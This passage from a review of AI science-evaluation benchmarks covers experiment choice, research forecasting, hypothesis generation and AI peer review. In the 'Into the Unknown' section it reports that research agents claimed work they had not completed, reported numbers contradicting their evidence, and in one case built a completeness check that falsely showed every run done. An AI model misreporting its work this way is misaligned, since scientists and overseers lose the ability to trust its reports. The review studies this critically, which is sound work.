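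*GeneBench-Pro* provides evidence of a related gap in data analysis. Models often noticed a warning sign in a dataset but did not adjust their analysis, so they chose the wrong statistical method or kept one that had looked plausible at first. The benchmark's designers generated the data, so a laboratory's particular preferences cannot explain these errors. But choosing a statistical method is a different task from choosing an experiment, so these results support the LabBench finding only indirectly.

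### Reading and deciding at the bench

Chemists also make smaller decisions while an experiment is under way, such as whether a reaction has finished or how to purify its product. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests such decisions with 756 questions, 664 on organic synthesis and 92 on materials science. Twenty-two people with laboratory experience wrote the questions from real laboratory material. Each question combines background with evidence such as a photograph, spectrum or instrument display, and the model has to explain what is happening or recommend what to do.

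Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. All eight are older than the agents that took LabBench. On 100 of the synthesis questions, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%. Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, within the PhD-level range of 40.8% to 48.4%. Since trained chemists also scored low, a model's score of 44% is not in itself a sign of poor judgement. Either the questions are hard for everyone, or the rubrics are strict about which answers they accept.

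Li and colleagues then replaced the images in those 100 questions with images from other questions of the same type. The models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so about half of it depended on having the right image. The 19.3% resembles a no-data baseline but may be lower than a true one, because a wrong image can mislead a model that would have done better with none.

These results don't establish the same gap between reading and choosing, because most answers received a single score from 0 to 3 for the interpretation and the decision together. Two experts also labelled the errors of the three best models on the 100 questions. On average, 40.0% of the labels were for misread or overlooked evidence, and 35.8% for a diagnosis or action that conflicted with the evidence or the rubric. In one misreading, a model blamed an overloaded sample for a pattern that the solvent had caused. As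 an example of conflict, a model that was asked how to sample a mixture of solid and liquid proposed analysing only the clear liquid.

By this count, misreading was slightly more common than deciding badly, the opposite of what LabBench would suggest. The count is only a rough guide. The experts could give one answer both labels, and they gave no label to 107 of the 266 imperfect answers. A wrong diagnosis also counts as a conflict with the evidence, although diagnosing a problem is a matter of interpretation.

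An evaluator could measure how much misreading the records contributes to poor choices of experiment by giving a model the same records twice, once alone and once with an expert's correct interpretation. If the model still chose the wrong experiment when given the interpretation, misreading could not be the reason. If its choice improved, misreading would explain part of its apparent weakness in choosing experiments. Gamow Labs could run this comparison on LabBench because it already has each laboratory's interpretation.

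## Judging follow-ups by later papers and by running them

Scientists more often start from a published paper than from another laboratory's files. Evaluators who ask a model to propose a follow-up to a paper have judged the proposal by whether researchers later did the same thing, or by whether it works when someone carries it out.

Judging follow-ups by later papers favours likely ones, while running them favours good ones. Many follow-ups are both, but some are only one. After almost any machine-learning paper, somebody will try the new method on another dataset, even if everyone can guess the result. Repeating the original experiment with different random starting values might be more useful, because the reported improvement may have been luck, but few people would publish the repeat. Later papers also leave out good experiments that nobody had the means to run.

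Most of these tests show the model real titles, abstracts or whole papers without anonymising them. The designers try to prevent recall by asking about follow-ups that appeared after the model's training cutoff or that nobody has published.

### Predicting a single later paper

*PreScience*, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Chicago, tests predictions against later papers, using about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. Models may learn from the first year's papers and must predict the second year's. In the task closest to proposing a follow-up, the model receives the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a target paper, typically two or three, and writes the target's title and abstract. *PreScience* does not anonymise the earlier papers.

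The earlier papers reveal part of the answer, because choosing what to build on is one of the authors' main decisions. In one example, the earlier papers included a study that looked for signs of unanswerable questions in a language model's internal activity, and another that found a simple linear pattern separating true statements from false ones. The real authors combined the two ideas by finding a linear pattern that marks unanswerable questions, and a GPT-5 agent proposed almost the same thing. In another task, models must predict the influential papers from the authors' identities and publication histories. The best methods get only about 6% or 7% of the entries right when the predicted list is as long as the real one.

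A model judge, GPT-5, scores each generated abstract from 1 to 10 for how closely its meaning matches the real one. This scale, called LACER, gives the judge automatically constructed examples that run from earlier work on the same topic up to a text with the same meaning. In a check against 250 expert rankings, LACER agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The average scores were:

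| Text submitted | LACER score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same subject category | 1.27 |
| One of the influential earlier papers, unchanged | 4.31 |
| GPT-5's prediction | 5.64 |
| Prediction by a GPT-5 agent that could search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

A model could score 4.31 by returning one of the papers it was given. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, a gain of 1.33 out of the 5.69 points available above that baseline, or 23%. The average alone therefore makes its predictions look closer to the real paper than they were. GPT-5 is now an old model, but the newer GPT-5.2 scored about the same (5.60). GPT-5.2's training data overlap the test period and it still did no better, so recall probably did not raise the scores much.

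The designers then used GPT-5 to simulate a year of research, starting from the literature of October 2024. A program formed teams of authors and chose earlier papers for each team to build on. GPT-5 wrote a title and abstract for each new paper, and the program added them to the literature for later teams to use. Over six repetitions, the simulated papers were consistently less diverse than real papers from the same months. Their novelty also fell over the year when compared with everything written up to that point, but hardly fell when compared only with the real papers from before the simulation. The decline therefore came from the simulated papers increasingly resembling one another, rather than from a return to older work.

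The simulated teams and reference lists were more varied than real ones, so *PreScience* traces the narrowing to the step in which GPT-5 wrote the papers. It may also have contributed that nobody ran the simulated experiments. GPT-5 therefore had no surprising results to work from, and such results are one reason real researchers change direction. Scoring proposals one at a time would not reveal the narrowing. A thousand laboratories could each receive a plausible suggestion from the same model and end up running nearly the same experiment.

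### Forecasting a whole field

A single target paper is a narrow standard, because other groups may have taken the same earlier work in other directions. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues compared forecasts with everything a field published next. They sorted machine-learning papers into 52 topics and set 12 monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025, which made 624 tests. In each test, a model drew on papers from April 2024 up to the cutoff, with nothing anonymised, and proposed five ideas. They then looked for matches in papers from roughly the next four months, such as 2 July to 31 October 2024 for the 1 July cutoff.

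For each idea, a program retrieved the ten most similar later papers. GPT-4.1-mini then gave each paper three scores from 0 to 3, for how well it addressed the same problem, used the same method, and carried out the specific idea. A paper counted as a match if the first two scores added up to at least 5 and the third was at least 2. No paper could count for more than one idea.

Li and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the earlier literature. The simplest gave the model up to 20 recent abstracts. Others selected relevant papers, grouped papers into trends, or added notes on older work to the recent abstracts. The most successful for every model was to condense up to 60 recent papers into one paragraph and forecast from that paragraph alone. GPT-4.1-mini also rated the breadth of a sample of forecasts from 0 to 12, without seeing which had come true:

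| Model | At least one match in five, from abstracts | At least one match in five, from summary | Share of ideas matched, from summary | Breadth, from abstracts | Breadth, from summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 76% | 30% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 95% | 53% | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62% | 95% | 55% | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 53% | 17% | – | – |

Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-4.1 easily, which is suspicious for such a small model. Its forecasts were much broader, and more papers can match a broad forecast. Across the sample, 21% of the narrowest forecasts matched a later paper, compared with 41% of the broadest. Summaries made each model's forecasts both broader and more successful, so some of the improvement may come from the added breadth. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference between models came from breadth.

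The percentages also depend heavily on the matching rule. When Li and colleagues counted only papers with the top score for carrying out the specific idea, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate with summaries fell from 53% to 5%. A forecast as broad as "improve the robustness of medical imaging models" would almost certainly come true, but it would not help a laboratory choose its next experiment. People also find it hard to judge whether a paper matches an idea. In an earlier version of the study, annotators' agreement was only 0.135, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

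The models may also have succeeded by recalling the target papers, which are from 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's success rate was 74% in periods its training data might cover and 73% in later ones. This is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 did not rely on recall, but the two periods had different numbers of papers, and the check did not cover the Qwen models.

Researchers' own papers are a better yardstick because they show how much agreement to expect among people working in the same field. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, without anonymising it, and write more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with papers from January to August 2026, and those papers with one another. The proposals agreed with the papers about 18% as much as the papers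 agreed with one another on ideas, and 26% as much on which earlier papers to cite. The proposals matched the papers much more often on the problem and its motivation than on the approach or research plan.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since a researcher writing in August could have read papers from January. Recall of the target papers does not seem to have helped the models, because those trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than newer ones that might have seen the papers.

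When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they thought least of those that shared no idea with any human paper. This suggests that the follow-ups researchers are likely to pursue overlap with the good ones, at least in the opinion of experts who have not seen the experiments run. A particular unmatched proposal could still be a good idea that nobody has tried.

*Reconstruction* (2026) is unusual in withholding the paper itself. It gives a model the paper's bibliography, with anonymous labels for the references, and asks for the paper's main idea. Seven models recovered the idea for 3.4% to 15.0% of 643 papers.

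Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object that scoring a proposal against a later paper "rewards recovery of one realized trajectory". They require each proposal to state in advance the result that would prove it wrong. Their test compares the written proposals, but a proposal in this form is also ready to run.

### Registering an experiment and running it

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents propose small experiments from a published paper and then had every experiment run. Kanke defines taste as the judgement of which experiments are worth running before anyone knows how they will turn out. The study tested six models in these steps:

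1. An agent reads a recent paper on language processing, called the seed paper, together with its code. All seven seed papers appeared in August or September 2026, so few published follow-ups existed for an agent to copy.
2. The agent searches the literature and registers five small experiments. Each registration includes a hypothesis, a method and one event that may or may not occur, such as a difference of more than 5 percentage points between two conditions.
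3. The agent gives the probability of each event and ranks the five experiments by how worthwhile they are.
4. A separate agent, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, carries out all five, including those ranked last. It does not see the probabilities or the ranking, and has at most 45 minutes on one machine. A rerun on a fresh machine determines whether the event occurred.
5. Three models audit each experiment for faithfulness to the registration, validity and research value. Two model judges also check whether earlier work had already answered the question.
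6. Each of the six models lists ten follow-ups from the seed paper alone, without searching the literature. An experiment counts as obvious if either of the two judges finds it on one of these lists.

A separate executor runs the experiments, so a model that programs poorly but has good ideas can still score well. But execution also affected the results. The auditors found fault with 18% of the experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 carried out and 3% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol carried out.

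The agents proposed 415 experiments, and the auditors and judges rated 194 of them (47%) as sound, valuable and new. Of the 415, 44% appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups. For one seed paper, which presented a faster way for a model to generate text, the four larger models all put the same experiment first, a check of the paper's correctness argument, both when working alone and when working in teams. Different agents also converged on the same ideas in the *PreScience* simulation.

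Three model reviewers also rated how far each experiment went beyond the seed paper and how many researchers would think of it. They judged 126 of the 415 experiments to be both non-obvious and more than a check or variation of the paper. Of those, 73 (58%) were rated sound, valuable and new, compared with 42% of the rest. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote two-thirds of the 126, so the comparison partly reflects which models wrote the proposals.

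The agents were less good at choosing among their own proposals. In 38% of cases, an agent's top choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well, with the agent's top choice ahead by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write obvious experiments first. Of the experiments in first position, 61% were on a list of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those in fifth.

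The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and they saw the results before ranking. An agent that agrees with them may therefore favour familiar experiments rather than good ones. Two of the three auditors were models that also took the test, and Kanke included no human researchers for comparison. The auditors could at least detect bad experiments. When another model planted a defect in each of ten completed experiments, they caught eight and flagged none of the ten originals.

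Kanke scored the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, and a forecast based only on how often such events occurred for the other seed papers scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, which was given only the seed paper and the registrations, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

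A good experiment has to answer its question, whatever the answer is, so whether the event occurred is a poor measure of quality. On one seed paper, four agents tested the same hypothesis about prediction errors, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three agents had set their threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests, and their events occurred in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Half of the sound experiments whose event did not occur still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. An evaluator who counted only passes would reward agents for testing things they already expected to be true.

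### Carrying out a scientist's own idea

*Into the Unknown* gives an agent a fixed follow-up question and tests how well the agent pursues it. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 research directions that follow up on their own papers. The agent receives the direction, the scientist's conditions, and the original paper with its code and data, and it can search the internet. The test leaves the source identifiable and guards against recall by using follow-ups that have never been published.

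Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The conditions cover integrity (for example, reported numbers must trace back to recorded results), completeness (the agent must supply all the required material) and sufficiency (the work must reach the scientist's standard). Of the 135 papers, 114 failed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 that passed on integrity, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines numbers in papers by AI research agents, reports the same totals.

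The integrity failures were often serious. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Some of these errors came from careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from that program's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

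The zero is harder to interpret, because a paper failed if it missed a single item in any group. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the others. Missing or inadequate files counted against 128 papers. These files included records such as a dated plan written before the experiments, and a scientist might forgive such gaps in an otherwise good paper. The judge recorded a missed scientific target in 83 papers, so the other 52 fell short in some other way. Relaxing the rule to 90% of the items still left most papers below the scientist's standard. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met that standard on only four of its 15 papers. It was also the judge, so its lead over the other agents should be treated with some caution.

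The scientist had already chosen the direction, so these results mainly measure execution. But about half of the directions left the agent to work out which experiment would settle the question. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and another was to find where a theory of plasma stops predicting the results of simulations. An agent could fail at these by designing the wrong experiment or by running the right one badly, and the overall verdict does not distinguish between the two.

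In *rTaste*, agents choose the question and the same two executors do the work for everyone, while in *Into the Unknown* a scientist chooses the question and each agent does its own work. The two papers therefore test ideas and execution separately. If a single agent both chose the question and did the work, a reader could not tell whether a weak paper was due to the idea or the execution.

### Building on improvements that were not real

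An agent working alone also has to choose follow-ups to its own results, and if it misreads one experiment, it may choose the next one badly. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the logs of 119 runs that agents had already completed for other benchmarks. There was no source paper to hide. A model judge extracted what the agent had concluded from each experiment, and Shi and colleagues compared this with the measured result where the logs contained one.

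One task was the nanoGPT speedrun, in which agents try to beat the record for training a small language model quickly. Across eight runs, 310 experiments had a logged result:

| Agent's reading of the result | Really beat the run's best so far | A later experiment built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 91% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 33% |

Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that was not real, mainly because of noise. Results from two runs of the same configuration differed by more than most of the agents' modifications changed them, so a single good result was weak evidence that a modification had helped.

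The agents extended apparent successes and mostly dropped apparent failures, as most researchers would. These choices were reasonable given how the agents had interpreted their results, and a judge who read only an agent's summary of those results might have rated the follow-ups highly. But the agents had already made the mistake of treating one run as proof, and running the same configuration again would often have been a better follow-up. A repeat run takes few resources and is unoriginal, and it would earn little credit on a test that rewards novelty or agreement with published papers.

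The 60% figure comes from one noisy task and should not be generalised to other research. Each logged result comes from a single run, so some of the improvements counted as real may have been luck, and some small real ones may have been missed. On five chip-design tasks, 29% of the claimed improvements were real. The agents on those tasks built on 52% of the results they had read as improvements and 60% of those they had read as failures, so their verdicts had little effect on what they tried next.

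In the chip-design logs, an agent's fourth and later attempts at the same idea took up 36% of the experiments but produced only 10% of the real gain. On nine of ten tasks across the three benchmarks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. Stronger runs may have had more ideas to try, so this does not prove that switching sooner would have helped the weaker ones.

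## Whether models propose alternative explanations

The agents in the nanoGPT speedrun built on false improvements because they overlooked a simple alternative explanation, that a single good result was luck. Chance is one of five kinds of alternative that a test can look for. In the invented yeast study, where cells lacking a gene survived heat better than normal cells, the five might be:

- another mechanism: losing the gene slows growth, and slow growth protects the cells;
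- a confounder: the laboratory kept the two strains in different incubators, and the altered strain was already used to warmth;
- a measurement artefact: the dye that marks dead cells enters the altered cells less easily, so some dead cells count as alive;
- chance: the laboratory tested only a few cultures, and the altered ones happened to do well;
- no effect: losing the gene makes no difference to survival.

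Because the data show a difference, a claim of no effect must attribute that difference to chance, an artefact or a confounder. If a model suggests only other mechanisms, its explanations all assume that the effect is real. A test would not reveal this if its answer key listed only mechanisms.

### Recognising an alternative and thinking of one

Recognising an alternative explanation in a list is easier than thinking of one, because the list shows that alternatives exist and the model only has to compare each option with the data. Tianyu Wu's reinterpretation test worked this way, with two candidate theories to choose from. If an evaluator asks "What else could explain this result?", the model has to find the candidates itself, but the question still prompts it to doubt the result. A scientist planning the next experiment gets no such reminder. To test that situation fairly, an evaluator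 would ask the model only to interpret the data or propose a follow-up, and record whether it raised an alternative.

Asking for alternatives also encourages long, generic lists. Batch effects and unmeasured confounders could affect almost any experiment, so a model that lists 15 such problems will probably include the one in the answer key. Evaluators can limit the number of alternatives and require the model to cite the detail in the data that suggests each one, such as the growth curves in the yeast study. They can also give no credit for alternatives that the model lists without seeing the data, but this would exclude generic alternatives that are correct, as chance was in the speedrun.

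### A test that lists every valid explanation

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles small enough for a program to list every explanation that fits. In one, the model gets a top view of a grid, showing which columns contain blocks, and proposes how the blocks might be stacked. If three columns contain blocks and each can be up to three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements fit. In the others, the model proposes causal networks that match the effects of disturbing each part, or logical rules that link parents' traits to a child's.

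If a model makes N proposals and M explanations fit the data, the program calculates three scores:

- validity = valid proposals / N;
- uniqueness = distinct proposals / N;
- recovery = distinct valid proposals / M.

Repeating a good explanation raises validity but not recovery, and adding wrong ones lowers validity. On the hardest logical rules, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar validity (68% and 65%), but GPT-4o recovered only 14% of the valid rules, while GPT-5 recovered 48%. A test that checked only whether each proposal fitted the data would have ranked GPT-4o slightly higher.

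The strongest models found nearly every answer to the smaller block and network puzzles, so Chen and colleagues tested larger ones. GPT-5 recovered 99% of the valid block arrangements when there were 27. When there were 125, it recovered 75%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65% and Grok-4 79%, although every proposal was valid. Picking a valid arrangement at random 125 times, ignoring earlier picks, would recover about 63%. The models did little better, even though their input included their earlier proposals.

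Extra attempts help little when a model strongly favours a few explanations. If each independent attempt produces a particular explanation with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of attempts on the logical rules, recovery did not reliably improve.

The models also tended to propose simple rules. In one comparison of seven models, none recovered any of the more complex rules that fitted the data. Asking for rules at each level of complexity in turn helped four of them find some, but GPT-5's overall recovery fell from 38% to 31% because it made fewer attempts at simple rules.

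HypoSpace includes one anonymised item based on real data, from yeast in which experimenters had disabled six genes, one or two at a time. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every rule that matched which cells lived and which died. The reported scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven rules fitted, which is too few to show the narrowing that appeared in the larger puzzles.

All seven models are now old, and the puzzles cover only rival mechanisms. HypoSpace treats every observation as true, so a model can't answer that a measurement was wrong or that a difference was due to chance.

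### Asking authors to rate ideas from their own papers

For most real results, nobody can list every possible explanation. Instead of checking models' ideas against a complete list, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023 in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used the model o3-mini to extract from each one the background, the puzzle the authors set out to solve and their hypotheses.

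One illustrative puzzle is why group loans, in which every member is liable if one defaults, have higher repayment rates than individual loans to similar borrowers. The human hypothesis is that members watch and pressure one another. A filter discarded any background or puzzle that came too close to the authors' hypotheses. The models then proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone, without any data.

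Bao and colleagues tested 26 models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering:

| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 |
| Reasoning with web search | o4-mini-deep-research, Tongyi-deep-research |
| Non-reasoning | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Grok-3, Grok-3-mini, Llama 3.1 (three sizes), Gemma 3 (three sizes), Phi-3-mini, Phi-4, Mixtral 8×7B, Ministral 3B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |

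The list has no Claude models and nothing close to the current frontier.

The non-reasoning models proposed similar ideas to one another, while the reasoning models' ideas were more varied. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether the reasoning models' ideas were more or less varied than the human authors' ideas.

According to the paper's summary, no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. The detailed results show only that scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses and that every model did so even less often. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain few null results because scientists publish few.

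The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked for "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses and null results are harder to publish. A model that avoided null results was arguably following the instructions. Many puzzles also take an effect for granted, so a model asked to explain, for example, why group loans have higher repayment rates has little reason to suggest that the difference doesn't exist.

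The counting method could also miss good alternatives, because it used a program that searched for explicit denials such as "no relationship". For example, a model might propose that more careful borrowers choose group loans and would have repaid anyway. This would imply that shared liability has no effect of its own, but the program would probably not count it as a null hypothesis. The program was 99.5% accurate on examples o3-mini wrote, but it may do worse on hypotheses with less obvious wording.

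The finding is therefore good evidence that these models rarely propose a null hypothesis when asked for publishable ideas, but weaker evidence of what they would do when shown a doubtful result. An evaluator could test that by showing models data from two groups that had received the same treatment, and comparing their answers when asked for publishable explanations with their answers when asked for all plausible ones.

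### Who answered, and what they preferred

Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 (6%) took part. The final data contained 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, after a test of whether participants understood the criteria and the removal of careless answers. Each scientist typically rated five ideas for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt the idea.

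Because so few scientists took part, the respondents might have been unrepresentative. They resembled the other invited scientists in academic age, publications, citations and past use of AI, and their research topics closely matched those of the whole collection. Giving more weight to types of scientist who seldom responded barely changed the results. These checks can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as curiosity about AI or irritation with it. But response bias can't explain the findings on similar ideas and null hypotheses, because those come from the text of the ideas, not the ratings.

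Authors preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is close to 1 when their meanings are very similar. An increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with ratings about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.32 points lower for novelty, on scales from 1 to 9. The same increase was associated with a 0.13-point rise in willingness to adopt an idea, even after controlling for its rated novelty, feasibility and probability.

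This is a serious problem for using such ratings to score alternative explanations, which by definition differ from the authors' explanation. Some of the preference may reflect knowledge, though, because the authors had finished their studies and may have had evidence for their own hypotheses and against others that was not given to the models.

The scientists' willingness to adopt an idea also depended more than twice as much on its probability as on its novelty or feasibility. That makes sense when choosing a project, but an unlikely alternative explanation may still be worth ruling out. The yeast researchers might think it improbable that their dye gives false readings and still check it, because the check takes little effort and a fault would invalidate the whole result.

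### How far model judges agree with scientists

Bao and colleagues then used the scientists' ratings to test model judges. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research the same criteria and scales as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or probability. The judges gave most ideas marks slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme marks where appropriate made little difference.

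They also trained a judge of their own, based on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, using pairs of ideas that one scientist had rated differently. In new pairs, the judges picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher this often:

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
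| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, asked to compare the two | 61% | 59% | 61% |

Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. Guessing would score 50%. Some results are lower because a judge that gave both ideas the same mark counted as wrong.

The gain from training depends on which model the trained judge is compared with. On novelty, the biology judge was 20 percentage points ahead of the best existing reward model, but 8 points ahead of o4-mini when o4-mini compared the ideas directly. Bao and colleagues distrust the direct comparisons because the answers changed with the order of the ideas and the wording of the question.

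The trained judge's input included the scientist's own hypotheses. Scientists rated ideas similar to their own as more probable and less novel, so the judge could have made many correct predictions just by measuring this similarity. An evaluator who used the judge to decide which alternative explanations were plausible might penalise those that differed most from the published one.

Scientists also disagree with one another. Bao and colleagues found that, in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, two reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between reviewers, close to the best judge's maximum of 0.35. The comparison is loose because the reviewers assessed whole papers and the authors assessed short ideas. Still, a correlation of 0.35 does not show that a model judge is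 much worse than a second scientist would be.

Because the judge's scores correlate at only 0.35 with scientists' ratings, small differences between models are hard to detect. Suppose scientists would rate model A's alternatives half a standard deviation above model B's. If the judge's errors don't depend on which model wrote an answer, its scores for the two models will differ by about 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.18 standard deviations. Detecting the difference from the judge's scores takes about eight times (1/0.35²) as many independent studies as detecting it from the scientists' own ratings.

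Adding more studies to the test won't correct a consistent bias in the judge. Suppose the judge gives long lists higher scores, which adds 0.2 standard deviations to model B's score and wrongly puts it ahead. A larger test would only make that ranking look more certain. Evaluators should therefore have scientists rate a sample of answers from every model, then check how often the judge agrees with the scientists and whether it favours particular models or styles.

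### Twelve models on the same paper

Some of the evidence on convergence doesn't depend on a judge. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* had models infer hypotheses from summaries of experiments, and also had them read each full paper and propose a new hypothesis that went beyond it. Twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI did both tasks repeatedly for the 52 biology papers and another 50 in materials science, producing 24,480 hypotheses.

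The study compared the answers by cosine similarity, using an OpenAI model to represent their meanings. The averages for answers about the same paper were:

| Answers compared | Materials, inferred | Materials, new | Biology, inferred | Biology, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Different models, same company | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Models from different companies | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

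New hypotheses about different papers were much less similar (0.39 for materials science and 0.30 for biology), so the measure did not score all scientific text as similar. The high scores for inferred hypotheses show that models gave similar answers, but not that the answers were correct.

The study also used the Vendi score to estimate how many different ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. The score is 1 if all ten are identical and 10 if they are completely unrelated. Asking ten models once each, instead of one model ten times, raised the score only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology, which are more realistic upper limits than 10.

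Consulting several models should therefore give a laboratory somewhat more varied answers than asking one model repeatedly, but not independent ones. If one model fails to mention a confounder, others may too, so their agreement is weak evidence that the favoured explanation is right.

The prompt probably added to the convergence. It required models to start from a gap or open question identified in the paper, and many papers contain only a few. Models also gave one hypothesis per run without seeing their earlier answers, so they could not avoid repeating them. Ten scientists given the same paper and instructions might also have produced similar ideas, but the study has no human comparison.

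Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of whether two explanations compete. "Losing the gene protects yeast from heat" and "Losing the gene does not protect yeast from heat" are rival hypotheses, but they would probably score as very similar because they share nearly all their words. Two differently worded accounts of the same mechanism might score as less similar. To measure the variety of explanations, an evaluator would have to group the answers by proposed cause.

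### Peer reviewers' objections as an answer key

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared published peer-review reports on 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models received the manuscripts from before peer review and could each make up to five criticisms. Their web searches excluded the publishers' sites, but the papers date from 2020 to 2025, so the models may have seen some of the published versions or reports in training.

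On average, one model made 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human reviewer made 26% of them. Three models together made 46%. The three models commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the human reviewer had commented on, but they often raised a different objection. The models also repeated one another more than people did. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two models matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers.

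GPT-5.4 decided which criticisms matched. In a check against 164 pairs that people had labelled, it was right 92.7% of the time, so it was far more reliable here than judges were at rating ideas. It recognised 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of non-matches. These error rates matter because true matches are rare. If 3.4% of pairs really match, the judge will report about 6%:

0.034 × 0.871 + 0.966 × 0.032 ≈ 0.06.

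Kim and colleagues reversed this calculation to correct their figures. The correction works if the judge's error rates are about the same for all pairs. Correcting a rating of quality this way requires knowing how the judge's errors vary with the answer.

Reviewers' objections don't cover every valid criticism of a paper. About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had written, yet specialists judged 82% of those to be correct. A test that scored models only against the reviewers would have counted all the unmatched criticisms as failures. Many objections also concern missing comparisons, unclear methods or unreliable code, so the matching rates do not show how often models find alternative explanations. To measure that, an evaluator would have to select the objections that offer another explanation for the result.

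*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) also used human criticisms, taken from reviews of submissions to a machine-learning conference. It added papers that its designers had altered to contain known limitations, which give a clearer answer key than the reviews. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the designer planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that models found nearly all of them. To make harder ones, the designer had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

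Planted faults are better for testing whether models notice artefacts and analysis errors than whether they propose rival mechanisms, because the test's designer knows what is wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers faulty citations, numbers and mathematics but leaves out missing controls and questions of interpretation, on the grounds that these generally have no clear correct answer.

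Later refutations could answer some of those questions. An evaluator would show the model the original data and check whether it named the problem that later researchers found. In the metformin case, the model might suggest that the genetic variant's effect would be smaller in other groups of patients. Well-known refutations are likely to be in the training data, so recent or obscure ones would make better test items. The evaluator would also need to include results that later held up, because otherwise a model could score well by doubting everything.

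## Predicting results that would tell explanations apart

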